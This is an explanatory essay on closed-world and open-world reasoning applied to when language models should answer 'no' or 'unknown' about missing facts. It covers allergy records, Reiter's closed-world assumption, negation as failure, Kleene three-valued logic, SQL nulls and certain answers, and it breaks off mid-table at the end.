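# Closed-world and open-world reasoning as a guide to when language models should abstain

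## Three answers to a question about a missing fact

The closed-world assumption and the open-world assumption are two ways of interpreting missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if the source neither states nor implies it. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement is unknown unless the source states or implies that it is false. The distinction comes from database theory and logic, where Raymond Reiter formally defined the closed-world assumption in 1978. It now matters in practice for language models because people use them to ask questions about records that often omit the fact they want.

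Suppose a patient's chart doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, and a doctor asks a language model whether the patient has one. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". Nothing in the chart supports "yes", and the choice between "no" and "unknown" depends on whether the chart's allergy list is complete, which the entries alone don't show. Say the list has two items, latex and ibuprofen. If a nurse went through the patient's allergies on admission and wrote down every one, the absence of penicillin is a good reason to answer "no". If somebody copied the two items from an old referral letter that happened to mention them, the right answer is "unknown".

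"No" has its ordinary ward meaning here: somebody checked and found no allergy. It does not promise that the patient will never react.

People who design medical records have had to decide whether to distinguish these answers. *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, from the standards organisation HL7, is part of FHIR, a format in which hospital computer systems exchange data. It distinguishes three cases: a record states that the patient has no known allergies, leaves allergies out, or states that nobody reviewed them. Version 1.1.0 of HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* has one code for "no known allergies" and another for "no information about allergies". *Quality statement 4* from NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, offers doctors three entries: "drug allergy", "none known" and "unable to ascertain". These come close to yes, no and unknown, but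 NICE explains "unable to ascertain" as doubt about whether a past reaction was allergic, which is narrower than nobody having asked.

Denials and gaps are both common in real charts. Cojocariu, Secades Barbado and colleagues (2017), in *Abstracts from the Food Allergy and Anaphylaxis Meeting 2016*, reviewed 1,408 patient histories from health centres in Pamplona. Of these, 824 had an entry for no known allergies and 275 had no allergy record.

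### Atoms, predicates, sources and rules

In logic, an *atom* is a single yes-or-no statement about named things, such as "patient 12 is allergic to penicillin". Its *predicate* is the property or relation it asserts, here "is allergic to". A *source* is the information an answer draws on, such as a chart, a page of search results, or the model's own memory. A *rule* is a general statement used to derive new atoms from existing ones.

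Rules matter because a fact that isn't written down can still follow from what is. A hospital might adopt the rule that anyone allergic to amoxicillin, a drug of the penicillin class, counts as allergic to penicillin. If a patient's chart lists an amoxicillin allergy, the answer about penicillin is then "yes", even though the chart never mentions penicillin. The choice between the closed-world and open-world assumptions arises only when the answer is neither stated nor derivable.

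Each assumption is crude when applied to the whole chart, because the chart, like most sources, is complete for some questions and not for others. The closed-world assumption treats every unlisted allergy, operation and relative as nonexistent. The open-world assumption treats them all as unknown, including the allergies that the nurse had ruled out.

### Where a language model's information comes from

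A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its information about patient 12 could come from three places, and a missing fact means something different in each.

Training adjusts a model's parameters but doesn't produce a list of facts that can be checked for gaps. When the model can't recall a fact, it is therefore hard to tell whether the training text lacked it or the model failed to retain it. The model shouldn't be able to recall a private medical record from training anyway.

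The text in front of the model is easier to reason about, since a doctor can paste in the chart, but it matters how much of the chart the model receives. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) compares models given a patient's full record with models given only passages picked out by a search tool. On questions about absent information, scores were mostly low and inconsistent for both, though the full record looked more promising. For one patient with no major procedures on record, the scores were 0.243 with the full record and 0.037 with the passages. Retrieved passages contain only part of the record, so a fact's absence from them is weak evidence that the record lacks it.

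Finally, the model may run a search or query a database itself. The meaning of an empty result then depends on a convention that the result does not show. In Oracle's record system, according to its *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints* documentation, an empty result means that nobody asked about allergies, so the model should answer "unknown". "No known allergies" has its own code. TELUS Health's *DwAllergyIntolerance* (2026) describes data from another system, in which a query for a patient with no allergies returns no records. An empty result there can mean that the patient has no allergies or, presumably, that nobody asked.

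### What counts as abstaining

*Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treats it as a matter of degree. In its scheme, the designer of a system sets up three scores between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses how to combine the scores.

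That scheme puts quite different situations under one name. If a stranger asks what is in patient 12's chart, the model should decline on grounds of privacy, even though it may have the answer. If a nurse asks "Is she allergic?" when the conversation has covered two women and several drugs, the model should ask which patient and which drug the nurse means. The question is unclear, but the model may have all the relevant facts. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) accept a request for clarification as appropriate abstention when a question is underspecified. For an ambiguous question, they also accept an answer to each possible reading.

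The penicillin question is clear and the doctor is entitled to ask it, so the only reason to abstain is lack of knowledge. Even so, Wen and colleagues' answerability score has no fixed value for it. If the allergy list is complete, the question is answerable and the answer is "no", but if the list is partial, the question is not answerable. Someone has to decide what penicillin's absence from the list means before anyone can say whether the model should abstain.

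*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models abstain when they should, describes abstaining as refusing "to answer definitively". This wording is more useful for missing facts because it covers both "I don't know" and a request for more information, which Wen and colleagues recommend as the next step after abstaining.

On this definition, "no" is an answer, not an abstention. A model that replies "no, the patient is not allergic to penicillin" has asserted that the atom is false. That reply can be wrong, and a doctor can prescribe based on it. "No" and "I don't know" are easy to confuse because both can follow from finding nothing, and people don't always separate them in conversation. Strictly, "the chart doesn't mention one" describes only the chart, but a hurried reader could well conclude that the patient has no allergy.

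Research on abstention has mostly overlooked this difference. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) reviews tests of unanswerable questions, insufficient context and omitted information. It concludes that they treat missing support as a reason to abstain, hedge or clarify, and that none of them tests when absence justifies a negative answer. A grader who treated missing support the same way would mark the model wrong for answering "no" from the nurse's complete list.

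### Over-closure and under-closure

Two errors are therefore possible. *Over-closure* is answering "no" because the source omits a fact, when the right answer is "unknown". *Under-closure* is answering "unknown" when the source is complete and the omission justifies "no".

| Allergy list without penicillin | Model answers "no" | Model answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Correct | Under-closure |
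| Not known to be complete | Over-closure | Correct |

Both terms concern what the source justifies, so a model can commit over-closure and still be right about the patient. It will usually be right, because true penicillin allergy is rare. NICE reports that about 10% of the general population claim a penicillin allergy and that fewer than 10% of people who think they have one are truly allergic, which puts true allergy below 1%. A model that answered "no" for everyone would seldom be wrong, but it would be wrong about every patient who is truly allergic, and those are the patients for whom the question matters.

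A dose of penicillin could harm those patients. *Management of penicillin allergy in primary care* reports that penicillins have been the most common cause of fatal and non-fatal drug-induced anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in the US and UK, though deaths are rare. The information that would prevent the dose may be in another record nearby. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* (Obeidat, Ud Din and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of papers for the same 88 patients. The clinical notes recorded allergy status for 25.0% of them, and the nurses' medication charts for 94.3%. The paper's counts imply that 66 patients had no allergy status in their notes, and that 62 of those had an entry on the medication chart. Most of these entries must have been denials of any allergy, since only nine of the 88 patients had an allergy on record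 anywhere, but a model reading only the notes could not have told which entries were denials.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, measured the errors caused by over-closure in a related task, calculating clinical risk scores from emergency notes. A language model read 1,200 synthetic notes, and ordinary code calculated the scores. When the code treated every undocumented finding as normal, it placed 8.5% of patients in a lower-risk category than their true one. When it kept "absent" separate from "unknown" and queried a simulated clinician, the figure was 0.1%. The 8.5% is not an estimate for a real emergency department, because Vera Zúñiga selected the cases so that half the notes left the risk category open. But information was often missing from the study's real notes too, and only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough to determine the category. MedCalc-Bench,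 the standard test of language models on these scores, nevertheless treats whatever a note omits as absent or normal.

The program kept the unknowns but asked only about those that could change the patient's risk category. The HEART score for chest pain counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. If a patient had 2 documented points and no result for troponin, a blood test worth up to 2 more, the program asked for the result because it could raise the total to 4, which is moderate risk. A patient with no documented points would be at low risk whatever the test showed, since the total could not exceed 2, so the program didn't need to ask. Choosing questions this way cut them from 1.78 per case to 0.92, with no loss of accuracy.

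Under-closure causes harm more slowly. If the nurse's list is complete and the model still answers "unknown", a cautious doctor may avoid penicillin and prescribe a broader antibiotic. NICE warns that giving such antibiotics to people with an unsubstantiated penicillin-allergy label may lead to antibiotic resistance and, in some cases, poorer treatment. *Penicillin allergy labels increase risks of MRSA colonization* (Keum, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also links the labels to surgical infections and higher mortality. This evidence comes from patients whose records list an allergy, so it shows the harm of avoiding penicillin but not how often an "unknown" from a model would lead a doctor to avoid it. Many doctors would just ask the patient, which takes a minute, but they can't do that if the patient is unconscious.

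Telling a model to be more careful does not remove both errors, because saying "unknown" more often reduces over-closure but increases under-closure. To avoid both, the model has to follow the rule that fits the source. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested this by giving models the same scenarios under an open-world rule, a closed-world rule and a mixed rule that closes only part of the record. Overall accuracy ranged from 71.18% to 99.86%, while accuracy on the scenarios whose right answer changes with the rule ranged from 18.23% to 99.31%. The best models switched almost perfectly when the prompt stated the rule explicitly. Others did not, and some answered "unknown" even when told to treat missing information as false.

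## The closed-world assumption and negation as failure

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined the closed-world rule that ClosureBench uses in its prompts. Raymond Reiter wrote the paper for a workshop in Toulouse, and it was published the following year. His example is an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects, with no entries for flights that don't exist. If the database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, Reiter concludes that the flight does not connect them. He defines this inference precisely and then examines when it is safe.

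### Reiter's definition

Reiter defines both assumptions in terms of proof. Open-world evaluation accepts only answers that can be proved from the database, and closed-world evaluation also treats every atom that can't be proved from it as false.

He illustrates the difference with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. Teacher a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The natural answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d, but open-world evaluation returns nobody, because no entry rules out c or d teaching B. To give such answers, an open-world database must also store the denials, which here means adding eight denials to four facts. The imbalance grows with size. An airline network of 1,000 cities has a million ordered pairs of cities, and if each city had direct flights to 20 others, the database would need 20,000 facts and 980,000 denials.

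The closed-world assumption supplies the denials without anyone storing them. Write DB for the database, ⊢ for "proves", ⊬ for "does not prove" and ¬ for "not". Reiter's definition then amounts to adding one set of statements to the database:

closed(DB) = DB together with ¬A for every atom A such that DB ⊬ A

Here A ranges over all the atoms that the database's predicates and names can form. A closed-world answer is anything that follows from closed(DB) by ordinary logic. Every atom is either provable or denied, so none is unknown.

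A database of three direct flights is small enough to work through by hand. The two rules below the facts define a route as a direct flight or a chain of direct flights.

```
direct(Vancouver, Toronto)
direct(Toronto, Paris)
direct(Paris, Toulouse)

route(x, y) if direct(x, y)
route(x, y) if direct(x, z) and route(z, y)
```

Four cities give 16 atoms with the predicate "direct", including four in which a city has a flight to itself. Three of these atoms are facts and the other 13 can't be proved. Of the 16 "route" atoms, six follow from the rules, such as the route from Vancouver to Toulouse, and ten don't. The open-world assumption leaves these 23 unprovable atoms unknown, and the closed-world assumption makes them all false.

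| Question | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a direct flight from Vancouver to Toronto? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse? | Unknown | No |
| Is there a route from Vancouver to Toulouse? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a route from Toulouse to Vancouver? | Unknown | No |

Reiter proved that a computer can answer closed-world queries without writing out the denials, by finding what is provable and then combining sets. To find the cities with no direct flight to Toulouse, it takes all four cities and removes Paris, the only one with a provable flight there.

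### When closing the world produces a contradiction

Suppose a patient got a rash after taking penicillin and codeine together, and the doctor wrote "allergic to penicillin or codeine". That entry proves neither allergy, so the closed-world assumption adds "not allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to codeine", which together contradict the entry. In general, a database containing only "P or Q" is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent when Reiter's rule adds "not P" and "not Q". In classical logic, the database then implies every statement, including those unrelated to P and Q, because everything follows from a contradiction.

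Open-world evaluation handles entries containing "or" by returning the "or" statement as the answer. In Reiter's example, four people are each in one of two cities, but the database gives a definite location for only two of them. Under open-world evaluation, a query for everyone's location returns the known city for those two and "one city or the other" for the rest.

Reiter could not say exactly which databases stay consistent when closed, but he proved that a large class, the consistent *Horn* databases, always does. In a Horn database, every statement is a fact, a rule with a single conclusion, or a denial such as "not both A and B".

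Closing a consistent Horn database keeps it consistent, because we can construct a set of true atoms that satisfies it. We start with the facts, apply the rules until they produce nothing new, and make every other atom false. Every rule then holds, since any rule whose conditions are all true has already produced its conclusion. A denial of "both A and B" could be broken only if the facts and rules proved both, in which case the database was already inconsistent. The construction fails on "P or Q", which is not a Horn statement, because nothing determines which of the two atoms to make true.

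Under the closed-world assumption, purely negative statements don't affect the answers from a consistent Horn database. If every allergy list were read this way, the entry "not allergic to latex" would be redundant, because leaving latex out would give the same answer.

### Minker's repair

Jack Minker proposed a *generalised closed-world assumption* in 1982 to handle "or" entries. The survey *Deductive database theories* (Grant and Minker, 1989) gives two equivalent definitions, one of which uses *minimal models*. A model is a choice of true atoms that satisfies everything in the database. It is minimal if making one or more of its true atoms false, without making any others true, would always violate something in the database. Under Minker's rule, an atom can be denied only if it is false in every minimal model.

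A chart that lists a latex allergy and "penicillin or codeine" has two minimal models, one with latex and penicillin and the other with latex and codeine. Aspirin is in neither, so the answer for aspirin is "no". Penicillin and codeine are each in one model, so the rule doesn't give "no" for either. The chart doesn't prove either allergy, so the answer for both is "unknown".

The other definition refers only to proofs. It rules out denying A if the database proves A itself, or if it proves "A or K" without proving K alone, where K is an atom or several atoms joined by "or". The requirement that K not be provable alone matters because the chart trivially proves "aspirin or latex" from the latex entry. Without this requirement, that statement would block the denial of aspirin.

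For a Horn database, Minker's rule gives the same answers as Reiter's. It is therefore still a closed-world rule, and it allows "unknown" only where someone has recorded a statement containing "or". If nobody asked about an allergy, the answer is still "no".

According to Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, Minker's rule misses some compound denials. Each minimal model of the chart contains only one of penicillin and codeine, so "not allergic to both" is true in all of them. Minker's rule can't derive this, because it adds only denials of single atoms. Suchenek had proposed a stronger rule that does derive it, which asserts any statement that leads to no new positive conclusions. Minker's rule is better for this patient, because the rash is no evidence that she tolerates at least one of the two drugs, so a doctor who later confirmed the penicillin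 allergy would be wrong to treat codeine as safe.

Both rules require a lot of computation. A database with 20 unrelated "or" entries of two atoms each has 2²⁰ (more than a million) minimal models. Suchenek and Sunderraman therefore see little hope of exact answers for large databases of this kind.

### Negation as failure

Reiter's definition depends on there being no proof, but it doesn't explain how a computer could establish that. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) gives a procedure for logic programming, where a program is a set of facts and rules. The computer works backwards from a query. It finds a fact or rule whose conclusion matches the query, replaces the query with any conditions attached to it, and repeats the process on those conditions. An attempt succeeds when no conditions remain and fails when a condition matches nothing. If every attempt fails after finitely many steps,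 the query *finitely fails*, and under Clark's rule the computer concludes that it is false.

The flight database is already a logic program. Asked for a route from Paris to Vancouver, the computer proceeds as follows:

1. It tries the first route rule, which needs a direct flight from Paris to Vancouver. No fact matches, so this attempt fails.
2. It tries the second rule, which needs a direct flight from Paris to some city z and a route from z to Vancouver. The only flight from Paris goes to Toulouse, so the query becomes a route from Toulouse to Vancouver.
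3. It tries the first rule on the new query. There is no direct flight from Toulouse to Vancouver, so this attempt fails.
4. It tries the second rule, which needs a direct flight from Toulouse to anywhere. There is none, so the last attempt fails too.

The computer infers that there is no route from Paris to Vancouver, but the program contains only statements of the form "there is a route if", which can never rule out a route. Clark answered that whoever writes such a program means more than they write down. A list of the ways something can be true normally implies that there are no others.

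The *completed database* makes this explicit by turning "if" into "if and only if". Apt, in a chapter on logic programming, points out that the order of the steps matters. One must first gather all the rules for a predicate into a single statement. If each route rule became an "if and only if" separately, the first would mean that only direct flights count as routes. Gathered together, the program becomes:

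```
direct(x, y) if and only if
    x = Vancouver and y = Toronto, or
    x = Toronto and y = Paris, or
    x = Paris and y = Toulouse

route(x, y) if and only if
    direct(x, y), or
    for some z, direct(x, z) and route(z, y)
```

The completion makes a predicate with no facts or rules false of everything. It also includes axioms stating that different names stand for different things.

Ordinary logic now yields the "no". By the definition of "route", a route from Paris to Vancouver needs either a direct flight between them or a direct flight from Paris to some city with a route to Vancouver. By the definition of "direct", the only direct flight from Paris goes to Toulouse, and none leave Toulouse, so there is no route. This argument goes through the same cases as the computer's search.

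Clark proved that whenever an atom finitely fails, its negation follows from the completed database. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar et al., 1983) proved the converse for Horn programs: any atom whose negation follows from the completion finitely fails. Together, the theorems make the search a reliable test of what the completion implies, but they don't show that the completion is true. Anyone who accepts that the program lists every flight and every kind of route has to accept the "no", but the search can't show that the program lists them all.

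The procedure also requires that the negated atom contain no variables, as Grant and Minker explain. Suppose a user asks for a city with no direct flight to Toulouse. A naive program would look for any city that has one, find Paris, and report that the negated query fails, even though Vancouver and Toronto are both correct answers. Apt and Bol (1994) report in *Logic Programming and Negation* that most systems for Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, make this kind of error.

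### How one new fact can withdraw a conclusion

Inference from silence is *non-monotonic*, unlike ordinary deduction, which is *monotonic* because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the airline adds a direct flight from Toulouse to Vancouver, the four cities form a loop, so every city has a route to every other. The computer must withdraw its "no" about the direct flight and all ten of its "no" answers about routes, so one fact overturns 11 of the 23 denials. The completed database doesn't prevent this, because the new fact changes its definition of "direct" by adding another "or".

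Apt shows that no better rule could avoid the problem. Suppose a method derives "not A" from a program made up only of facts and rules for what is true. If the method were monotonic, it would still derive "not A" after someone added A as a fact, which would be a contradiction. Any consistent method that draws negative conclusions from positive information must therefore be able to withdraw them.

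Apt and Bol distinguish two reasons for using such inferences. In the static use, the information is complete, as in a timetable, and leaving something out is shorthand for a denial that somebody could in principle write out. In the dynamic use, someone draws a conclusion from incomplete information and may have to withdraw it, as when they hear that Tweety is a bird, conclude that Tweety can fly, and then learn that Tweety is a penguin. Inferring "no" from the nurse's complete allergy list is static, but inferring it from the list copied out of an old letter is a dynamic guess, because a later entry may reveal an allergy that the patient had all along.

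### What a "no" from silence presupposes

The inference depends on four conditions: the source records every positive fact, it names every individual, different names stand for different individuals, and the search for a proof is exhaustive. Each can fail while the others hold.

Reiter writes that the closed-world convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If nobody knew whether teacher a taught student C, leaving that pair out of the table would wrongly imply that a did not. Rules can turn one omission into many wrong answers. Suppose the Toulouse–Vancouver flight exists but a clerk forgot to enter it. The database then gives 11 wrong "no" answers. The rules must be complete as well as the facts. If a train ran from Toulouse to Paris, a traveller could make a journey for which the database finds no route, even with every flight recorded correctly.

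Under the closed-world assumption, a missing entry can produce a false alarm or false reassurance, depending on what the designer chose to record. Suchenek and Sunderraman describe a database of five orders in which the only entry about delays is that order 2 is late, so the other four are assumed to be punctual. If most orders were late, recording the punctual ones would take fewer entries, and any unlisted order would be assumed late. A forgotten entry makes a late order look punctual in the first design and a punctual order look late in the second. Allergy lists record the dangerous drugs, so under the same assumption a forgotten entry makes a drug look safe.

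Grant and Minker describe *protected* databases, in which a user who knows of a gap can flag an atom that the system must not assume false. The flag also carries through the rules to conclusions that depend on that atom. If the clerk had heard of a Toulouse–Vancouver flight but couldn't confirm it, flagging that one atom would turn all 11 wrong answers into "unknown". This doesn't help with gaps that nobody suspects, and flagging atoms one at a time is laborious when a source is complete for some predicates and not for others.

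The condition that every individual has a name matters for general questions. In the three-flight database, each of the four cities has at least one flight in or out, so if asked whether any city has no flights, the computer would answer "no". If Banff has no flights, that answer is wrong, but even a complete database of flights would not mention Banff. Logicians call the missing premise a *domain closure axiom*, which for this database is "everything is Vancouver, Toronto, Paris or Toulouse". Without it, the denials cover only those four cities, and the answer to the general question remains unknown.

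A more common problem in medicine is that one drug often has several names, such as paracetamol and acetaminophen. If a complete allergy list contains "paracetamol" and a doctor asks about acetaminophen, a search that compares names finds no match, and the answer under the closed-world assumption is a dangerous "no". Apt illustrates the same point with a program that lists fire, air, water and earth as elements. Concluding that mud is not an element requires an axiom that "mud" is not another name for earth. Grant and Minker include such *unique name axioms* among the basic axioms of a database. A hospital can satisfy these axioms by converting every drug name to a standard one before searching.

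The search may stop too early. The only route from Vancouver to Toulouse involves two changes of plane, so a program that allowed just one would find nothing, and a "no" based on that result would be false. A language model that checks only a few retrieved passages of a chart may make the same mistake.

A search may also never stop. If we add Banff to the database by name, with no flights, and keep the new flight from Toulouse to Vancouver, a computer looking for a route from Vancouver to Banff will go through Toronto, Paris and Toulouse, return to Vancouver and start again. The search never finishes, so the query neither succeeds nor finitely fails. The completed database doesn't settle whether a route exists either. By its definitions, Vancouver has a route to Banff if and only if Toronto has one, Toronto if and only if Paris has one, and so on round the loop. These statements hold whether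 all four cities have a route to Banff or none does.

Reiter's rule nevertheless gives "no", because no proof of a route exists. Grant and Minker make the same point with two rules, "R(a) if R(b)" and "R(b) if R(a)". In their ranking of the methods, every denial obtained by finite failure also follows from the completed database, and every denial that follows from the completed database also follows from Reiter's assumption, but the reverse does not always hold.

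For flights, the computer can instead start from the facts and apply the rules until they yield no new routes, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many pairs of cities. If it has found no route to Banff by then, it has searched exhaustively and the "no" is justified. Programs that can build endlessly many new names, as arithmetic does with numbers, may never reach that point. Apt proves that for some such programs no procedure can list all the atoms that Reiter's rule makes false.

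## Unknown as a third truth value

Practical questions often combine known and unknown atoms. Suppose a hospital keeps patients in for an hour after their first dose of an antibiotic if they have ever reacted to penicillin or have severe asthma. One patient's chart confirms severe asthma, but her allergy list comes from an old referral letter, so whether she has ever reacted to penicillin is unknown. If a nurse asks whether the patient has to stay, a model should still answer "yes", because the asthma alone is enough.

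Three-valued logic can be used to determine when such answers are possible. It adds "unknown" to "true" and "false" and includes rules for combining the three. "Unknown" does not indicate how probable a statement is, and it differs from the "undefined" status that circular rules can produce.

### Strong and weak Kleene logic

The best-known rules come from the logician Stephen Kleene. According to *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues, 2026), he developed them for the theory of computation, where the third value stood for a result not yet determined. In his *strong* logic, false ranks below unknown and unknown below true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged.

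In *weak* Kleene logic, one unknown part makes the whole statement unknown. The two systems agree on "not", and they agree with ordinary logic when every part is known. They differ as follows, whichever part comes first:

| Parts | Strong "and" | Strong "or" | Weak "and" | Weak "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, unknown | Unknown | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| False, unknown | False | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
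| Unknown, unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Under the strong tables, a model that lacks one premise can still answer "yes" to an "or" question if another part is true, and "no" to an "and" question if another part is false. Under the weak tables, it has to abstain on every question that mentions the missing fact, including whether the asthmatic patient has to stay. Vera Zúñiga's risk calculator worked in line with the strong tables when it skipped blood tests that could not change a patient's category.

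The weak tables suit errors better than missing facts. Aldini and colleagues attribute the same tables to Dmitri Bochvar, whose third value means "meaningless" and is "infectious". If a program divides by zero while evaluating part of a formula, the whole result may be worthless. But a past reaction to penicillin either happened or didn't, even if nobody wrote it down.

Aldini and colleagues also describe a logic by John McCarthy in which the order of the statements matters, because the computer reads from left to right and halts at an error. In this logic, "true or unknown" is true, but "unknown or true" is unknown. A model would make this kind of mistake if it looked for the penicillin reaction first, found nothing and stopped. If it had started with the asthma, it would have answered correctly.

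The strong tables are justified by considering both values an unknown part could have. If the whole statement has the same value whether that part is true or false, the table gives that value, and otherwise it gives "unknown". This also works for longer statements, provided that each atom occurs only once and the unknown atoms don't depend on each other.

Filling a gap can therefore turn "unknown" into a definite answer but can't overturn a definite answer. In *Coping with Incomplete Data*, Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020) require this property of any many-valued logic meant to give correct answers from incomplete data. Closed-world denials lack it because a new fact can overturn them.

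### Nulls in SQL databases

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, uses Kleene's strong truth tables to handle missing values. In 1979 Edgar Codd, who invented the table-based model behind SQL, proposed handling missing values with a marker called a *null* and three-valued logic. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) describes his approach as one of the first of its kind and controversial ever since.

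In the table below, every patient is on a ward, but nobody has recorded which ward patient 12 is on.

| Patient | Ward |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1 |
| 12 | null |
| 13 | 2 |

Suppose a user asks for every patient whose ward is 1 or is not 1 (SQL writes "is not equal to" as `<>`):

```
SELECT patient FROM Admissions
WHERE ward = 1 OR ward <> 1
```

The query returns patients 11 and 13. For patient 12, SQL evaluates both comparisons as unknown, so the "or" is unknown too. A WHERE clause keeps only the rows for which its condition is true, so it drops patient 12, even though she meets the condition whatever her ward is. Even the condition `ward = ward` would drop her, as an example in *No More Nulls!* (2023) shows.

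SQL therefore reasons with three truth values, but a row is either in the result or not, and a query treats unknown as false. Patient 12's absence looks the same as that of a patient who fails the condition. A language model that runs the query and reports that patient 12 doesn't meet the condition has committed over-closure. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) adds that SQL treats unknown as true when it checks data against a constraint, because it rejects the data only if the constraint is false. A constraint that ward numbers must be below 10 would accept patient 12's null.

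A null can also mean several things. Aref and colleagues cite a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of nulls. The most common included marking a value that exists but is unknown, an attribute that doesn't apply, and a value deliberately left out. If patient 12 were an outpatient with no ward, it would arguably be correct for SQL to drop her.

### Certain answers

To say when SQL is wrong, we need a standard that doesn't depend on SQL's own rules. The usual one treats an incomplete database as standing for many complete ones, each of which results from replacing the nulls with actual values. A *certain answer* is a row that the query returns on every one of them. Researchers first proposed this in the late 1970s, and Tomasz Imieliński and Witold Lipski developed the theory in a 1984 paper. For a query Q and an incomplete database D:

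certain(Q, D) = the rows that are in Q(D′) for every complete database D′ compatible with D

Patient 12 is a certain answer to the ward query, because she meets its condition in every complete version of the table.

In the usual version of this definition, nulls can be replaced but nothing else can change. The database is closed except where it has a null, much like the protected databases that Grant and Minker describe. Console and colleagues also give an open-world version, in which a compatible database may contain extra rows. A denial based on a missing row is then never certain, because some compatible database contains that row.

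Guagliardo and Libkin's *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* shows how much a single null can distort a query's results. Its example is a bookshop database with three orders, numbered 1 to 3, and two customers. John has paid for order 1. Mary has also made a payment, but its order number is null.

| Question | SQL's answer | Certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for order 2 or for an order other than 2? | John | John and Mary |
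| Which customers have no paid order? | Mary | None |
| Which orders are unpaid? | None | None |

SQL misses Mary in the first case, just as it missed patient 12. In the second case it gives a wrong answer, because Mary may well have paid for order 2. SQL checks whether she has a paid order by looking for an order number that matches her payment. Every comparison with the null is unknown, so the search returns nothing, and SQL treats her as having no paid order.

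SQL's empty list for the last question matches the certain answer, but it is easy to misread as meaning that every order has been paid for. Mary may have paid for order 2 or for order 3, so neither is certainly unpaid. But at least one order must be unpaid, since two payments can't cover three orders.

Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, explains how SQL produces wrong answers like the one about Mary. When one SQL query contains another, the inner query returns only rows for which its condition is true, which treats unknown as false. If the outer query then applies "not", both become true, whereas Kleene's "not" would have kept unknown as unknown. The mistake resembles inferring "not allergic" from a partial allergy list. It occurs only with negation, and Libkin proves that queries built only from "and", "or" and "there is" never return wrong answers in SQL,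 though they can miss answers that are certain.

Guagliardo and Libkin tested how often this happens by taking queries containing negation from a standard business benchmark and from textbooks, and running them on generated data with nulls inserted at random. Every query returned some wrong answers even when only 0.5% of the values that could be null were null, and in extreme cases almost all the answers were wrong. Since they chose a kind of query prone to this error, these results don't show how many SQL queries in general return wrong answers.

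SQL works this way because computing certain answers exactly can take too long. A single way of filling the nulls that removes an answer is enough to show that it isn't certain, but proving it certain requires ruling out every such way, and 20 nulls with ten possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations. Shortcuts exist for many queries, but the general problem is *coNP-hard*, so a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the database's size would settle a famous open question in computer science by proving that P equals NP. SQL's procedure is so simple that it provably can't compute certain answers in general.

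Returning only certain answers takes less computation if a method is allowed to miss a few of them. Libkin's method does this by keeping "unknown" throughout a query. It counts a row as absent from a table only if the row could not match any row in the table, however the nulls were filled. The method was efficient in theory, but Guagliardo and Libkin found that some queries ran out of memory on databases of fewer than 1,000 rows.

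A later method calculates two lists, one of certain answers and one of possible answers. To find the members of A that are not in B, it starts with the certain members of A and removes any that match a possible member of B. Similarly, a ward's list of patients who can safely take penicillin should leave out everyone who might be allergic, not only those with a recorded allergy.

Half of the test queries ran less than 4% slower this way. Some ran over a thousand times faster, because the original queries had spent most of their time finding wrong answers. Others ran at a quarter to half of their original speed. In these tests the method found every certain answer that SQL found, but Console and colleagues cite a later study in which it missed more of these answers as the amount of missing data grew.

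Some database researchers want to drop the third value. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020) shows that a version of SQL that treats unknown as false can express the same queries, often with identical results. Aref and colleagues report that the two versions agree on all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks, and that users in one study preferred two values by about two to one. This is good evidence that two values are easier to program with, but using them doesn't make the answers more certain, which the 2020 paper treats as a separate problem.

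Aref and colleagues go further and propose removing nulls from the query language. One way is to give each attribute its own table. Patient 12 would then appear in the list of patients but have no row in the table of wards. That avoids SQL's strange comparisons, but somebody still has to decide whether the missing row means she has no ward or nobody recorded it.

### Jack, Anne and George

Hector Levesque published a puzzle in 1986 that shows how a question can have a definite answer even when a relevant fact is unknown. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, George is not, and Anne's marital status is unknown. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

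The puzzle does not include whether Anne is married, but the answer is "yes". If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. One of these must be the case, so the answer is certain in the database sense.

Kleene's strong tables don't yield this answer. "Jack is married and Anne is unmarried" combines true with unknown, which gives unknown, and so does "Anne is married and George is unmarried". Joining the two statements with "or" also gives unknown. The tables treat Anne's status as two separate unknowns, although it is the same unknown in both statements and at least one of the statements must be true. The SQL ward query omitted patient 12 for the same reason.

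| Method | Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? | Who is the married person? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | Yes | Jack |
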